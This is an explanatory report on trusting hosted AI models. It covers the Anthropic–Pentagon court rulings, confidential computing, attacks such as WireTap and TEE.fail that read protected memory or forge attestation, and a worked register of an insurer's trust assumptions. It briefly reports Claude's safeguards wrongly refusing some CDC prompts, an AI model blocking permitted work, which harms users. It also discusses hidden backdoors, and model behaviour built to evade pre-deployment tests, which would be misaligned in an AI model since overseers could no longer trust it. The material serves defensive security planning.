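Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

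The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors, and of "drift" if Anthropic introduced new data. He was alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch", and that its chief executive had told the Pentagon the company didn't object to that use.

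The most detailed public description of the technical arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin set out evidence from Anthropic that the government hadn't rebutted:

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and behaviour. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.
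3. Once the model is running, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, and can't see the prompts.
4. The model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new one and deliver it as a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

The version for national security users gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual prohibitions.

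By August, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This is considerably better evidence than an ordinary provider statement, because the Pentagon had access to the systems where Claude was running, expert staff and a strong motive to contradict Anthropic, yet didn't produce a contrary account. Still, nobody reported an independent test of Anthropic's claim, which covers only these deployments.

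The government's remaining worry in the California case was that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports a similar argument from the other case, that the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission, and that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

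Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August, and found that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. She noted that the government hadn't explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. That was a fair criticism, but testing is a limited safeguard here. It can reveal that a model refuses ordinary military requests, but is much less likely to reveal a behaviour that someone designed to appear only in rare circumstances, for the same reason that a customer's tests can miss a host that recognises them.

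On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

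The crucial word in the law was "manipulate", which is listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it therefore meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and didn't cover a contractor who openly enforces its terms. The majority held that no bad motive was necessary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, explains that on this reading the word means only skilful arrangement, operation or control. CCIA has an interest in the question because it represents companies that could face the same treatment, but its concern is reasonable. Every developer controls how its next model behaves, and so manipulates its product under the majority's definition. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in refusing the Pentagon's terms.

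The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than the outcomes suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems and change a running model. The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she was applying. Its ruling may not be final. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported in October that Anthropic had requested a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably agree to one.

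For other customers, the answer depends on who runs the model:

| Where Claude runs | Can Anthropic change the running copy? | Can Anthropic stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon systems | No, on the evidence in court | No, on the evidence in court |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not by itself, because AWS holds the copy | Yes, if AWS agrees to a request |
| Services that Anthropic runs, including Claude in Foundry | Yes | Yes |

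The commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using that version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. A hospital could easily have the same problem, since its letters also mention diseases and drugs that a filter might flag as dangerous.

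In June 2026, AWS cut off Bedrock customers' access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, after the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to shut down both that model and Mythos 5, as Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) describes. Customers who had already built on Fable went without it for almost three weeks.

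## Encryption and hardware attestation

Most of those failures would have done less harm if the host had been unable to read the data it held. Large hosts already encrypt customers' data, but ordinary encryption doesn't protect it while the model is running. Newer hardware can, and it also lets a customer or developer check which software is handling the data. However, its makers never promised that it would resist someone who can open the machine, as the host can.

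### Encrypted except in use

Encryption in transit protects a discharge letter between the hospital and the service endpoint, so someone who taps the network sees only scrambled text. Encryption at rest protects what the host writes to disk, so someone who steals a drive or a backup but not the key can't read it. Neither hides anything from the service itself, which has to decrypt the letter before the model can use it.

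*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that a model multiplies numbers representing the prompt by its weights, and that the processor needs both in unencrypted form to do this. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model has to load all of its weights, and its record of the text so far, for every token it generates. A busy service therefore keeps readable weights in memory all day. Without confidential computing, an infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to the *Security Model* of Cohere, which develops and hosts language models.

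Homomorphic encryption would solve this problem by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a reply that takes ten seconds would take more than a day.

### What a customer-managed key changes

Hosts normally manage the keys for stored data themselves. Many also let the hospital create its own key in the cloud's key management service and decide who may use it. The hospital's key never leaves that service. The host encrypts each file with a separate data key, then has the key service encrypt the data key with the hospital's key. To read the file, the host must have the key service decrypt the data key.

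This lets the hospital withdraw the host's permission, after which the host can't unlock any more data keys. The hospital can also destroy its key, which makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable, including forgotten backups. The key service logs each request, so the hospital might notice the host unlocking files in the middle of the night or after the contract ended.

While the host has permission, it can decrypt the files at any time. The log records that the service used the key but not what happened to the data afterwards, so a routine summary and an engineer's snooping could produce the same entry. Withdrawing permission does not protect text that the host has already decrypted and copied.

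Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the host can reach a cloud's own key service, both physically and over the network. An intruder who took over a developer's AWS administrator account could also use the service to decrypt the weights without seeing the key, by finding the encrypted weights and editing the key's policy.

### Protecting a prompt

Confidential computing reserves a protected area of a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, for one program or one virtual machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory and keeps out all other software, including the host's operating system. It also disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines.

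Large models run on accelerators, so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a protected mode in which it exchanges encrypted data with a protected area on the main processor. Some accelerators lack such a mode. A host can reserve one of these for the protected area's use, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

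If the hospital used a service built this way, a letter would go through these steps:

1. The host starts a protected area and loads the program that will run the model.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the public key.
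4. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches a version the hospital has approved.
5. The software encrypts the letter with the public key and sends it. The host's other machines can pass it along but can't read it.
6. The program decrypts the letter inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

The report has to contain the public key. Otherwise, the host could show the hospital a genuine report from a protected machine and receive the letter on an ordinary one. Alternatively, the hospital can encrypt letters with a key held in a key service, which releases the key only to a program with an approved measurement.

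The hospital should also ask where the letter is decrypted. Some designs decrypt it when it reaches the host, then forward it to the protected area. This can still protect the weights, but it lets the host read every letter. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which prompts become readable in two places, the server that first turns the text into tokens and the machine that runs the model. The post defers discussion of the first server's security.

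### Protecting the weights

For the developer, the key service does the checking:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before giving them to the host, which stores only the encrypted copy.
2. The host starts the protected area, and the hardware measures the program as before.
3. The program sends the developer's key service a signed report containing a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs.
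5. If both are in order, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them onto the accelerator.

The developer has to keep the approved list up to date. If an old version of the program has a known flaw but is still on the list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

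The location of the key service matters even more. If the service belongs to the host, the host may be able to bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key service elsewhere, but then has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a key service that runs inside the protected area, so the key never leaves that area. RAND's two strictest security levels effectively require this arrangement, which is hard to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage for a key.

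A service can protect letters and weights at the same time. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that attestation must then be mutual. The hospital and the developer both have to approve the program, since it will handle secrets from both. If the developer compiles the program alone, the hospital can't be sure that nobody added a feature for copying letters. A reproducible build solves this problem by letting each party compile the published source code independently and check that it gets exactly the same file.

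### Current services

The best-known working example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024. It runs requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac on servers with Apple's own chips. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple lists the measurements of that software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Apple also says the servers delete each request after answering it and give its staff no way to log in.

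The public log is the most valuable part, because a user's device will refuse to send requests if Apple tries to secretly route them to software that isn't in the log. Still, Apple makes the chips, the server software and the device that checks them, so its customers have to trust one company for nearly everything. The system also does little for a developer worried about its host, since Apple uses it to run its own models.

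AWS, Google and Microsoft sell the components for a similar system, and Microsoft and Google rent out protected H100s. A hospital could use these to run a model with published weights, but it can't put Claude in its own protected area without Anthropic's cooperation. AWS hasn't described a way for customers to check the attestation reports from Bedrock's Mantle engine, but a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group gives some support to its claim that operators can't access the underlying Nitro machines. Cohere sells a hosted service designed to hide prompts and replies from whoever operates the infrastructure.

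Anthropic's design, which it called early research, would put a small loader in a separate virtual machine and run only programs that several engineers had reviewed. Until accelerators could share encrypted memory with the rest of the machine, Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for the physical security of the data centre and the software that separates virtual machines. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

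The post also argues that a subpoena can't compel a provider to hand over prompts it can't read. That's true of past prompts, but a court might order the provider to start recording new ones. To obey, the provider would have to change the program, which would change its measurement, and the hospital's software would then stop sending letters. ChatGPT users had no such warning in 2025 when OpenAI stopped deleting their chats.

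### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. They ran Llama 2, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on Intel servers with and without protection. They also ran the smallest version on a protected and an ordinary H100 rented from Microsoft:

| Hardware | Overhead from protection |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
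| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| Intel SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 4.4–7.5% |

A doctor waiting for a summary would hardly notice most of these delays. On the H100, the overhead came mainly from moving data to and from the GPU and starting each calculation, so it shrank as the GPU did more work per request. TDX added about 6–7% overhead to searching a collection of documents before answering, as the hospital's software might do with old records.

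The H100's figure is low partly because the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory, though that memory is harder to tap than an ordinary memory module because it is in the same package as the GPU chip. The links between H100s are also unprotected, so a model spread across several of them has to send its traffic through the CPUs, which cuts the speed between machines from about 40 gigabytes a second to 3. The largest models need many accelerators, so a single-GPU test of a small model is poor evidence of the overhead of protecting Claude. NVIDIA's next generation, the B100, encrypts both the memory and the links, but no cloud company offered it in protected form when Chrapek and colleagues ran their tests.

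They also found that protected GPUs could cost twice as much per token as protected Intel processors when handling one request at a time. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, but the result is plausible because small jobs leave most of an expensive GPU idle. The cost difference probably matters more to a hospital running its own small model than to a host that serves thousands of customers together.

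Talaria, which hides a customer's text from the GPU behind random masks, has the GPU do only the multiplications that involve weights. The customer's protected virtual machine does everything else, such as comparing tokens with one another and choosing the next one, and also keeps the cache. Huang and colleagues found that Talaria's replies were identical to the unprotected model's when both used the same random seed.

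With up to 32 customers on eight GPUs, Talaria was also faster than giving each customer a separate protected copy of the model. But it can't process several customers' prompts together, so the first word of a reply takes longer to arrive than on an ordinary service.

### Attacks through the memory slot

In October 2025, two groups of researchers published three physical attacks on protected memory. Each used an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices in the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven's device cost less than €50.

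| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Read encrypted memory traffic and extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses to read and alter protected data on Intel and AMD machines |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Extended the WireTap approach to current Intel and AMD protection, and defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation |

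The attacks work because these processors save time by always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone watching the memory can therefore learn to recognise repeated values.

The theft of the attestation key is the most serious result. According to The Hacker News (2025), WireTap extracted one from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The hospital's software would accept the signature as valid and send its letters to that machine.

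Keysight notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. That exclusion matters because many customers buy this protection to avoid trusting the host, whose employees install the memory. It would matter little if the hospital feared only hackers on the internet. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail, a physical attack, takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, which a host has.

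A technician would still have to reach the right machine, take it out of service and avoid the cameras. A large cloud company seems very unlikely to do this as a matter of policy to read discharge letters. The danger to a developer is greater because the thief needs only one of the many machines that hold its weights. RAND's two strictest levels call for hardware that resists physical attacks, and these processors don't appear to provide that by themselves. The attacks therefore lend some support to Habryka's claim that a competent team with physical access could copy Claude's weights.

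### The vendors' replies and later fixes

Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection it had promised, as it had explained in a 2021 publication. It said it wouldn't register them as security flaws, but it recommended a setting on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the later attack didn't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP.

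These replies are consistent with what the companies had published, and no chip can resist every attack by someone with a laboratory. But a hospital that reads Cohere's claim that its prompts are safe "even from the operator" could easily assume this includes an operator who opens the machine. It should check whether a service lists physical attacks among the threats it doesn't address.

A full repair requires new hardware. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that an older consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

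Several interim measures are instead meant to prove who owns the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD can issue signing keys tied to a particular cloud company. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes using a separate security chip to show that a protected machine is in a known data centre. Sakurai's system matches the processor's unique number against a certificate from the machine's owner, which adds about five milliseconds to a check.

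These measures should stop a criminal who buys a server, extracts its key and pretends to be AWS, but they don't help a hospital that distrusts AWS, because they prove only that AWS has the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines and leaves that risk to the owner. A customer who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the host therefore still has to trust the host's guards and technicians.

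Some attacks don't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys, using software alone. Anyone who controls such a machine could forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. AMD published a notice about the first stage of the attack, which relied on a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. It told the researchers that one of its experts "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the second stage. Customers can't rely on the version number in the report, but they can protect themselves by refusing all reports from Milan processors.

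### Who still has to be trusted

Even if the host can't read anything, a customer or developer still depends on several other parties:

| Party | What the defender has to believe |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | The protection has no usable flaw, and nobody has stolen the keys behind the signatures |
| Attestation service | It rejects forged reports and those from machines with known flaws |
| Code reviewers and builders | The approved program doesn't leak anything, and the running file matches the source code they read |
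| Model developer | The weights are the right ones and contain no hidden behaviour |
| Host | It keeps attackers away from the machines and keeps the service running |

Checking an attestation report involves a chain of certificates and a list of known flaws, so many customers use an attestation service, such as the one Microsoft offers for Azure. If the host runs both the protected machine and the service that approves it, the hospital may again have to trust the host. It can avoid this by checking the chip maker's signature with its own software.

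A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved program logs all the user data it receives, attestation will still succeed. Someone has to read the code, including the third-party libraries that make up much of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the program doesn't need, which reduces both the amount of code to review and the opportunities for attack.

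This review may not cover the model itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so its measurement stays the same whichever weights it decrypts. The hospital could therefore receive a correct report and still get replies from the wrong model. To prevent this, the loader could check the weights against a fingerprint and include the result in its report. Even then, reviewers can't read the billions of numbers in the weights the way they read code. A model with access to email or the web could also send a letter out of the protected area through a channel the program allows.

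### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

All of this depends on encryption and signatures that attackers can't break. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks to confidential inference includes a mathematical breakthrough against the algorithms that protect weights, prompts or attestation reports. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

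The statement doesn't name the algorithms or explain the methods. That's sensible while the weak algorithms are still in use, but it means defenders can't tell what to fix first. A weakness in how two computers agree on a key could expose recorded connections, one in signatures could let somebody forge attestation reports, and one in storage ciphers could expose encrypted weights. The new standards replace methods for agreeing on keys and signing, so the weakness may be in those methods, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

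The statement also doesn't mention confidential computing. Anthropic and OpenAI can change the encryption on their own servers, but chip makers decide how processors sign attestation reports. AMD's reports use elliptic-curve signatures, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. A host could therefore finish its own post-quantum migration and still depend on the older signatures for attestation.

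Hospitals may have more to lose than developers from a thief who records encrypted data now and decrypts it years later. Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value once better models appear, but a patient's letter can stay sensitive for life. Changing the encryption later won't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so the hospital should ask when its host will use the new standards for connections to the endpoint, starting with the services that receive its most sensitive letters.

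## How to write down residual trust, with a worked example

A customer can use an assumption register, such as a spreadsheet, to record its residual trust. The register is a dated list of trust assumptions that gives the evidence for each one, the person responsible for it and the plan if it turns out to be false.

This example uses an insurer instead of the hospital because an insurer also fine-tunes a model and, in the EU, must by law keep a register of its technology suppliers. Suppose a European health insurer receives 4,000 medical letters a week. Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock summarises each letter for a claims handler, and a smaller Bedrock model, fine-tuned on past claims, sorts the letters by type of treatment. Both models run in one European region through the `bedrock-runtime` address, with the retention mode set to `none`. The insurer and its figures are invented, but the rules are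 those AWS and Anthropic had published by late November 2026.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

The statement "The provider secures the model" is too vague to test. "The provider" might mean AWS or Anthropic, "the model" might mean Opus or the fine-tuned one, and "secures" might mean protects against theft, tampering or careless staff.

A better entry would be, "Bedrock refuses any call to the fine-tuned model that doesn't come from the claims application." An engineer can test this by trying a call from another account. The entry covers much less than the slogan. For example, it leaves out what AWS staff could do, so the team has to write another entry for them. This makes the register longer, but evidence could now prove each entry wrong.

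### Eleven fields

The insurer's entry for retention shows what each field is for:

| Field | What belongs there | The retention entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that could turn out to be false | AWS writes no letter or summary handled by Opus 4.8 to durable storage |
| Asset and layer | What is at stake, and where | Letters and summaries, on any disk on AWS's side |
| Party trusted | Whoever has to make the claim true | AWS |
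| Evidence and date | What supports the claim, and when someone last looked | AWS's data-retention page, 23 November 2026; a script that reads the setting daily |
| Grade | The kind of evidence | Stated for the storage, tested for the setting |
| What would make it false | The likeliest ways to be wrong | A fault, or an engineer at AWS, copies letters into a log |
| How the insurer would notice | An alarm, a test or "no way" | The script catches a changed setting; nothing would reveal a forgotten log |
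| Consequence | The harm if the claim is false | Thousands of diagnoses sit where the insurer doesn't know to look |
| Fallback | What to do that day | Stop sending letters and have claims handlers read them |
| Owner | One named person | Head of the cloud team |
| Review date | The latest date for another look | 5 January 2027 |

The entry's owner should be someone who can act on it. Securosis complained that anyone with the right kind of key could change the retention setting for a whole account with one call. The head of claims may care most about the letters but can't revoke those keys.

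The script can also check which retention modes the model allows. AWS publishes a machine-readable list for each model, but only at the `bedrock-mantle` address. The insurer uses the other address, so its script has to query both. If AWS removed `none` from the list for Opus, the insurer's calls would start failing, which would be inconvenient but much better than finding out later that AWS had been keeping the letters.

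Engineers also need to check the right setting. One of Bedrock's interfaces has an option called `store`, but AWS warns that even when it is set to false, some models may keep a copy for safety review, and that the customer can't retrieve it. A register entry that cites `store=false` as evidence that nothing is retained could therefore be wrong.

### Five grades of evidence

The grades are a working convention, and a team could choose others:

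| Grade | What supports the claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The provider has published it | Mistakes, and changes to the page |
| Contracted | The provider owes it under an agreement | Whether anybody actually does it |
| Audited | An independent examiner tested it and reported the result | Anything outside the audit's scope or period |
| Tested | The customer or another outsider tried it on the live service | Anything that has no visible effect |
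| Attested | Hardware has signed a report of the running software | What that software does, and whether someone opened the machine |

Ranking these from one to five doesn't work, because the best kind of evidence depends on the claim. An auditor who searches AWS's disks for old prompts can learn far more about deletion than the insurer could from any number of test prompts. But the insurer's own test is better than an audit that ended in March for checking whether Opus has changed since Tuesday.

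A contract can promise less than the documentation, as AWS's does on storing prompts. An insurer that upgraded its retention entry from "stated" to "contracted" would therefore be citing a document that permits the storage it wants to rule out. Contracts may also depend on documentation. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) noted that AWS's authority to transfer data for abuse detection now came from the service documentation instead of an explicit instruction in the contract.

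Stated evidence is strongest when the provider admits something unwelcome. AWS has no reason to invent the claim that it keeps all Fable traffic, so the insurer can treat that claim as nearly certain. AWS's promise to delete the traffic within 30 days is also stated evidence, but it deserves much less confidence.

Each grade applies to a claim, not to a company. The insurer should write "audited" only if it finds the relevant test in the report, because a clean report may exclude from its scope the company that does the work. An entry can also have two grades, as the retention entry does.

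### Nine more entries

The other entries need the same fields. The first table covers the claims and the evidence, all of which the insurer last read or collected in November 2026. For the fine-tuned model, the insurer relies on AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, which says that training data is used only for fine-tuning.

| Entry | Claim | Asset and layer | Party trusted | Evidence and grade |
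|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | AWS runs the Opus 4.8 weights that Anthropic delivered | Base weights, on disk and in memory | AWS | AWS's account of copying models into closed accounts: stated. Weekly identity test: tested |
| Fine-tuned weights | AWS uses the training letters only to fine-tune the insurer's model | Training letters and fine-tuned weights | AWS | AWS: stated |
| Model version | Opus 4.8 stays the same until AWS retires it | Base weights | AWS and Anthropic | AWS's description of models as static: stated. Weekly comparison with old replies: tested |
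| Human review | Nobody at AWS or Anthropic reads letters sent to Opus 4.8 | Abuse-review store | AWS | AWS's abuse-detection page: stated |
| Isolation | Bedrock refuses calls to the fine-tuned model from outside the claims application | Fine-tuned weights | AWS, and the insurer's own administrators | Failed call from another account: tested |
| Deletion | After the insurer deletes the fine-tuned model and destroys its key, nobody can read a leftover copy | Fine-tuned weights and backups | AWS | AWS's description of its key service: stated |
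| Region | AWS processes every letter in the EU | Letters, in memory and on disk | AWS, and the insurer's engineers | AWS's documentation: stated. Search of the insurer's code: tested |
| Legal orders for data | An order to hand over stored letters would find none from Opus 4.8 | Letters and summaries, in any store | AWS | Same as retention |
| Loss of service | The insurer can handle claims for three weeks without Opus 4.8 | Claims handling | The insurer itself | Practice run: tested |

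The second table covers what happens if a claim is false:

| Entry | False if | How the insurer would notice | Consequence | Fallback | Owner and next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | AWS loads altered or compressed weights | Test letters get worse summaries | Handlers rely on bad summaries | Handlers read the letters | Head of model testing, January |
| Fine-tuned weights | AWS trains another model on the letters | An invented patient from the training set turns up in another model's replies | Claimants' details leak | Delete the model and train a new one elsewhere | Data protection officer, March |
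| Model version | Someone updates or swaps the model | New replies differ from old ones | Approval tests no longer apply | Switch to an approved second model | Head of model testing, January |
| Human review | AWS starts reviewing Opus traffic | AWS changes its page; otherwise no way | Strangers read diagnoses | Stop sending letters | Data protection officer, January |
| Isolation | Permissions or AWS's checks fail | The test call succeeds | An outsider draws claimants' details out of the model | Disable the model's key | Head of security, March |
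| Deletion | AWS holds a copy that the key doesn't protect | No way | The model outlives the contract | None | Head of the cloud team, on leaving |
| Region | An engineer picks a global routing profile | The code search finds a model name starting with `global.` | Letters leave the EU | Block global profiles | Head of the cloud team, January |
| Legal orders for data | The retention claim fails, or a court orders AWS to start recording | AWS's notice, if the court allows one | A litigant or government gets letters | Send new letters elsewhere | Head of legal, June |
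| Loss of service | The second model does badly, or there are too few handlers | The next practice run | Late payments | Pay urgent claims first | Head of claims, June |

The isolation entry covers only the part the insurer can test. A full register would add a line for the isolation of cached letters and another for AWS's separation of one customer's machines from another's. Timing requests from two accounts gives some evidence about the cached letters.

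The entry for loss of service originally read "Anthropic's models will remain available", but that had already proved false when Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that it had to disable the model abruptly. Although the insurer can't forecast the next order, it can find out how long it could cope without the models.

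AWS could also stop the service because the customer missed an email. If AWS suspects misuse, it emails questions to the address on the customer's account, and it reserves the right to suspend customers who don't reply. An insurer could lose its claims assistant this way if its account still lists a former employee's address.

A developer would use the same fields but write different claims. Its entry for base weights might be, "A technician who can log in to the host's machines can't copy the weights." Few of the insurer's fallbacks would help the developer, since it can't withhold weights it has already delivered.

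### What the entries change in the design

Seven of the ten entries would do less harm if the letters didn't name anyone. The insurer can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with codes before sending a letter, keep the list of codes on its own machines, and put the names back into the summary. The letters used for fine-tuning need the same treatment, so that the model doesn't learn names from them. Removing names matters most for the deletion entry, which has no fallback.

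Removing names isn't perfect. If the software missed a name in 1% of letters, 40 named letters a week would still reach AWS. Even without a name, a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. The insurer should therefore keep the other entries, though it can list less severe consequences in several of them.

The insurer could make a smaller change based on the human-review entry. If it extracts the text from scanned letters on its own machines and never sends images, AWS's exception for apparent child sexual abuse images doesn't apply.

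The insurer can adopt the organisation-wide policy that blocks every retention mode except `none`. It can name Opus 4.8 explicitly in its software and require a new approval before any model upgrade. The weekly tests can use invented letters mixed in with ordinary traffic.

Using Google's cloud as a second host for the same Claude model would help if AWS had an outage, but not if a government ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model. It also wouldn't avoid Anthropic's retention rules for Fable, which Anthropic applies on every platform that offers the model. A model from another developer would protect against more of these problems. In June, the insurer could also have moved from Fable to Opus, since Anthropic left its other models running.

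A second host is also another company the insurer has to trust. If the insurer splits its letters between two hosts, they all stay confidential only if both hosts behave well, so the extra availability weakens confidentiality somewhat. A good compromise is to test the second host every month with invented letters and send it real ones only in an emergency.

The insurer also needs a plan for leaving AWS. AWS manages and stores the fine-tuned model, so the insurer should assume it will have to train a replacement. It can do that fairly quickly if it has kept the cleaned training letters, the training settings and a set of summaries that its medical staff have approved. It should test the plan once before it has to leave.

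### A new model that requires human review

Now suppose the head of claims wants to use Claude Fable 5.2, because it copes better with long and contradictory letters. Fable requires the retention mode `aws_review`, so the insurer's own policy blocks the first call. The data protection officer then reopens the register:

| Entry | With Opus 4.8 | With Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | AWS keeps no letters | AWS keeps every letter and summary for up to 30 days |
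| Human review | Nobody reads letters | AWS's reviewers may read any letter, but nobody at Anthropic does |
| Deletion | Concerns only the fine-tuned model | AWS also has to delete the review copies on time |
| Region | Letters stay in the EU | Copies stay in whichever region processed the request |
| Legal orders for data | An order would find no letters | An order could find about 17,000 letters |
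| Model version | Opus writes every summary | Opus may write some of Fable's summaries |

The 17,000 figure is 30 days of letters at 4,000 a week. For the region entry, the insurer has to check whether it can call Fable 5.2 without a global routing profile, because Fable 5.1 required a US or global profile at launch.

The last row is easy to miss. When AWS launched Fable 5, it said that Opus 4.8 would answer prompts that Fable's safeguards flagged as harmful, including some about health. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, Opus might summarize a letter about an overdose, and the insurer's identity test could then raise a false alarm. AWS charged only Opus prices for those prompts, so the insurer might be able to tell from its bill how often this happens.

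Anthropic's own 30-day deletion rule has exceptions for data that its safety systems have flagged and data that the law requires it to keep. For the deletion entry, the insurer should ask whether AWS makes the same exceptions, because people are most likely to read the flagged letters. Anthropic also offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data. If AWS could supply something similar, the insurer could notice unexpected readers.

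The insurer has options other than refusing the new model. It could send Fable only the hardest 5% of letters, with names removed, from a separate AWS account. That would put 200 letters a week under the new rules and leave about 860 in storage at any time. The insurer might also qualify for Anthropic's temporary zero-retention exemption. AWS would then add `none` to that account's allowed modes for Fable, so the script could confirm the approval. But the exemption expires on 31 December 2026, and Anthropic can withdraw it earlier. An insurer that started on 5 December would need another arrangement within 26 days.

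Sending the hardest letters seems reasonable if Fable does clearly better on invented ones. Otherwise, the insurer would be accepting six worse entries for no clear benefit.

### When to review an entry

A yearly review is too slow for most of this. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, counted 13 material changes to AWS's Service Terms in 115 days. At that rate, about 40 changes would build up between yearly reviews. Some would concern products the insurer doesn't use, such as the coding tool Kiro, but somebody has to look at each change to know whether it applies.

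The insurer should therefore keep its review dates as a backstop and rely mainly on events:

| Event | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|
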